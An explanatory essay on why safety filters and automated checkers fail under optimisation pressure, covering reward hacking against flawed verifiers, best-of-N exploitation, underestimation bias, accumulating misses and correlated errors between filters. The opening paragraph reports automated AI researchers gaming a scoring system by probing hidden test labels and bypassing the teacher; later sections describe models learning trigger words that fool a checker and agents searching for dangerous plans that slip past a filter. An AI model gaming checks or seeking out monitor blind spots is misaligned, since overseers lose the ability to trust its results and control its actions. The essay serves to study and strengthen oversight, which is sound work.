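Anthropic's automated researchers could use the system that scored their methods as often as they liked, and they exploited it in a similar way. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

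*Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates random mistakes, which do not depend on the particular answer once its correctness is fixed, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. In a common type of reinforcement learning, random mistakes only weaken the training signal, by the factor

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate.

Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode, so J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, is about 0.83. If those mistakes were random, an agent trained on the filter's verdicts would still get a signal in the right direction. But if the filter makes a mistake systematically, an agent can learn to trigger it.

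In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models to do sums with decimals and deliberately adding flaws to the program that checked the answers. Random mistakes slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. The same happened when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

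Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it, and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python" instead, they learned to write something like a computer program and invent its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. In a third test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers it received.

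The checker's miss rate changed with the models' behaviour, even though its rules stayed the same. In some runs, accuracy collapsed even though the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A filter's miss rate can therefore be much higher once an agent has learned from its verdicts than it was when measured before training.

### Searching for a plan that passes

An agent can also find a filter's mistakes without any training, by considering many plans. Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is dangerous yet passes the filter. If the agent examines 1,000 independent candidates, the chance that it finds such a plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the filter makes this mistake a tenth as often, the chance falls to about 10%, but it rises back to about 63% if the agent examines 10,000 candidates.

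The agent may find a dangerous plan without choosing it. If most plans pass the filter and the agent picks at random from those that do, its risk stays at about 0.1% however many plans it examines. If the dangerous plans always have the highest predicted reward, the risk rises to the full 63%. Search is therefore most dangerous when harmful plans also look rewarding, as shortcuts often do.

Developers already use a simple form of search called *best-of-N sampling*. A language model writes N answers, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer is good, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N may also make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

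*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy, about the rate at which real raters disagree. The chosen answers got worse beyond 16 candidates. Random mistakes in labels can average out over a large dataset, but a reward model trained on a limited number of labels has fixed errors. Picking the highest-scoring answer then favours answers that the model overrates. Using several reward models reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, according to work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

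Some systems instead keep trying until an answer passes a test. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of faulty ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct programs and 4 faulty ones pass, so a program that passes has an 83% chance of being correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't raise the chance that a passing program is correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an earlier result that wrongly accepted answers limit this method no matter how much computing power it uses.

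A filter that is accurate on average can therefore be unsafe for an agent that searches. For the same reason, Overman and Bayati's bound on overseer error has to hold for every action, including those the overseer judges least accurately.

### Why the safest-looking action looks too safe

Searching for the action with the lowest estimated cost also tends to make an agent underestimate the cost of the action it chooses, even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each with a true cost of 10, and its estimate for each is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lowest estimate will be 8 unless all ten are 12, which happens about 0.1% of the time. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate will nearly always expect a cost of 8 and incur a cost of 10.

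Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found this bias in agents that learn to earn reward while keeping their costs below a limit. In general,

E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q,

where Q is the true cost of each action and ε is an estimation error that averages zero. They compared the estimates of two established training methods with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. In various simulated environments, the estimates were consistently and significantly too low. Each estimate also feeds into the estimates for earlier states, so the errors build up, and actions that break the limit can look safe.

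Their remedy keeps a memory of unsafe states that the agent has visited and raises the estimated cost of similar ones. It significantly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as existing methods. But the memory contains only states that the cost function has already marked as unsafe.

### Misses that add up

Even without training or search, misses accumulate. An agent that attempts one dangerous action per 1,000 will make about ten dangerous attempts in 10,000 actions. A filter with auto mode's measured miss rate of 17% will let through 1.7 of them on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 82%. The filter could miss no more than about one dangerous action in 1,000 if that chance is to stay below 1%.

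Misses may also come in clusters. If all ten attempts in a run are of the same kind, and the filter cannot detect 17% of kinds, then 17% of runs have ten misses and the rest have none. A run is then less likely to contain a catastrophic miss than if misses were independent, but if the damage adds up, as with leaked customer records, the expected harm is the same.

### A second filter with the same blind spots

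Adding a second filter seems an obvious remedy. If each filter misses 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, only 0.17², or about 2.9%, get past both. If the filters tend to miss the same actions, the share is larger:

share that both miss = m² + φ × m(1 − m).

Here m is the miss rate of each filter, and φ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table shows the results for the run of 10,000 actions with one dangerous attempt per 1,000, assuming that misses are independent from one action to the next.

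| Filters | Dangerous actions missed | Average number let through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 1.7 | 82% |
| Two, independent | 2.9% | 0.29 | 25% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 8.4% | 0.84 | 57% |
| Two, identical mistakes | 17% | 1.7 | 82% |

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converts the average correlation between their mistakes into a number of effective votes:

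effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With a correlation of φ = 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

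Some overlap is natural because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many questions on which people disagreed. But shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Safety filters might be more or less correlated than these judges, so the third row of the table is only an illustration.

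Anthropic's study of dangerous commands provides some evidence that the commands a classifier misses are also harder for people to catch. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed, but they refused only 6.

Goel and colleagues find that the overlap between language models is growing. They measure how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict:

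similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

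Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. If this trend continues, a second filter from another company will add less protection as models improve. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or earlier, so it does not measure the overlap between current safety filters.

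Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, students gained more when their supervisor's mistakes differed from theirs. Both findings are correlations, and nobody has yet shown that making a supervisor less similar to its student would cause larger gains.

A second filter is more likely to help if it works differently from the first. For example, if the first filter reads only the command, the second could be a trial run. Designers can test how much two filters overlap by giving both the same dangerous actions, but only for dangers that somebody already recognises.
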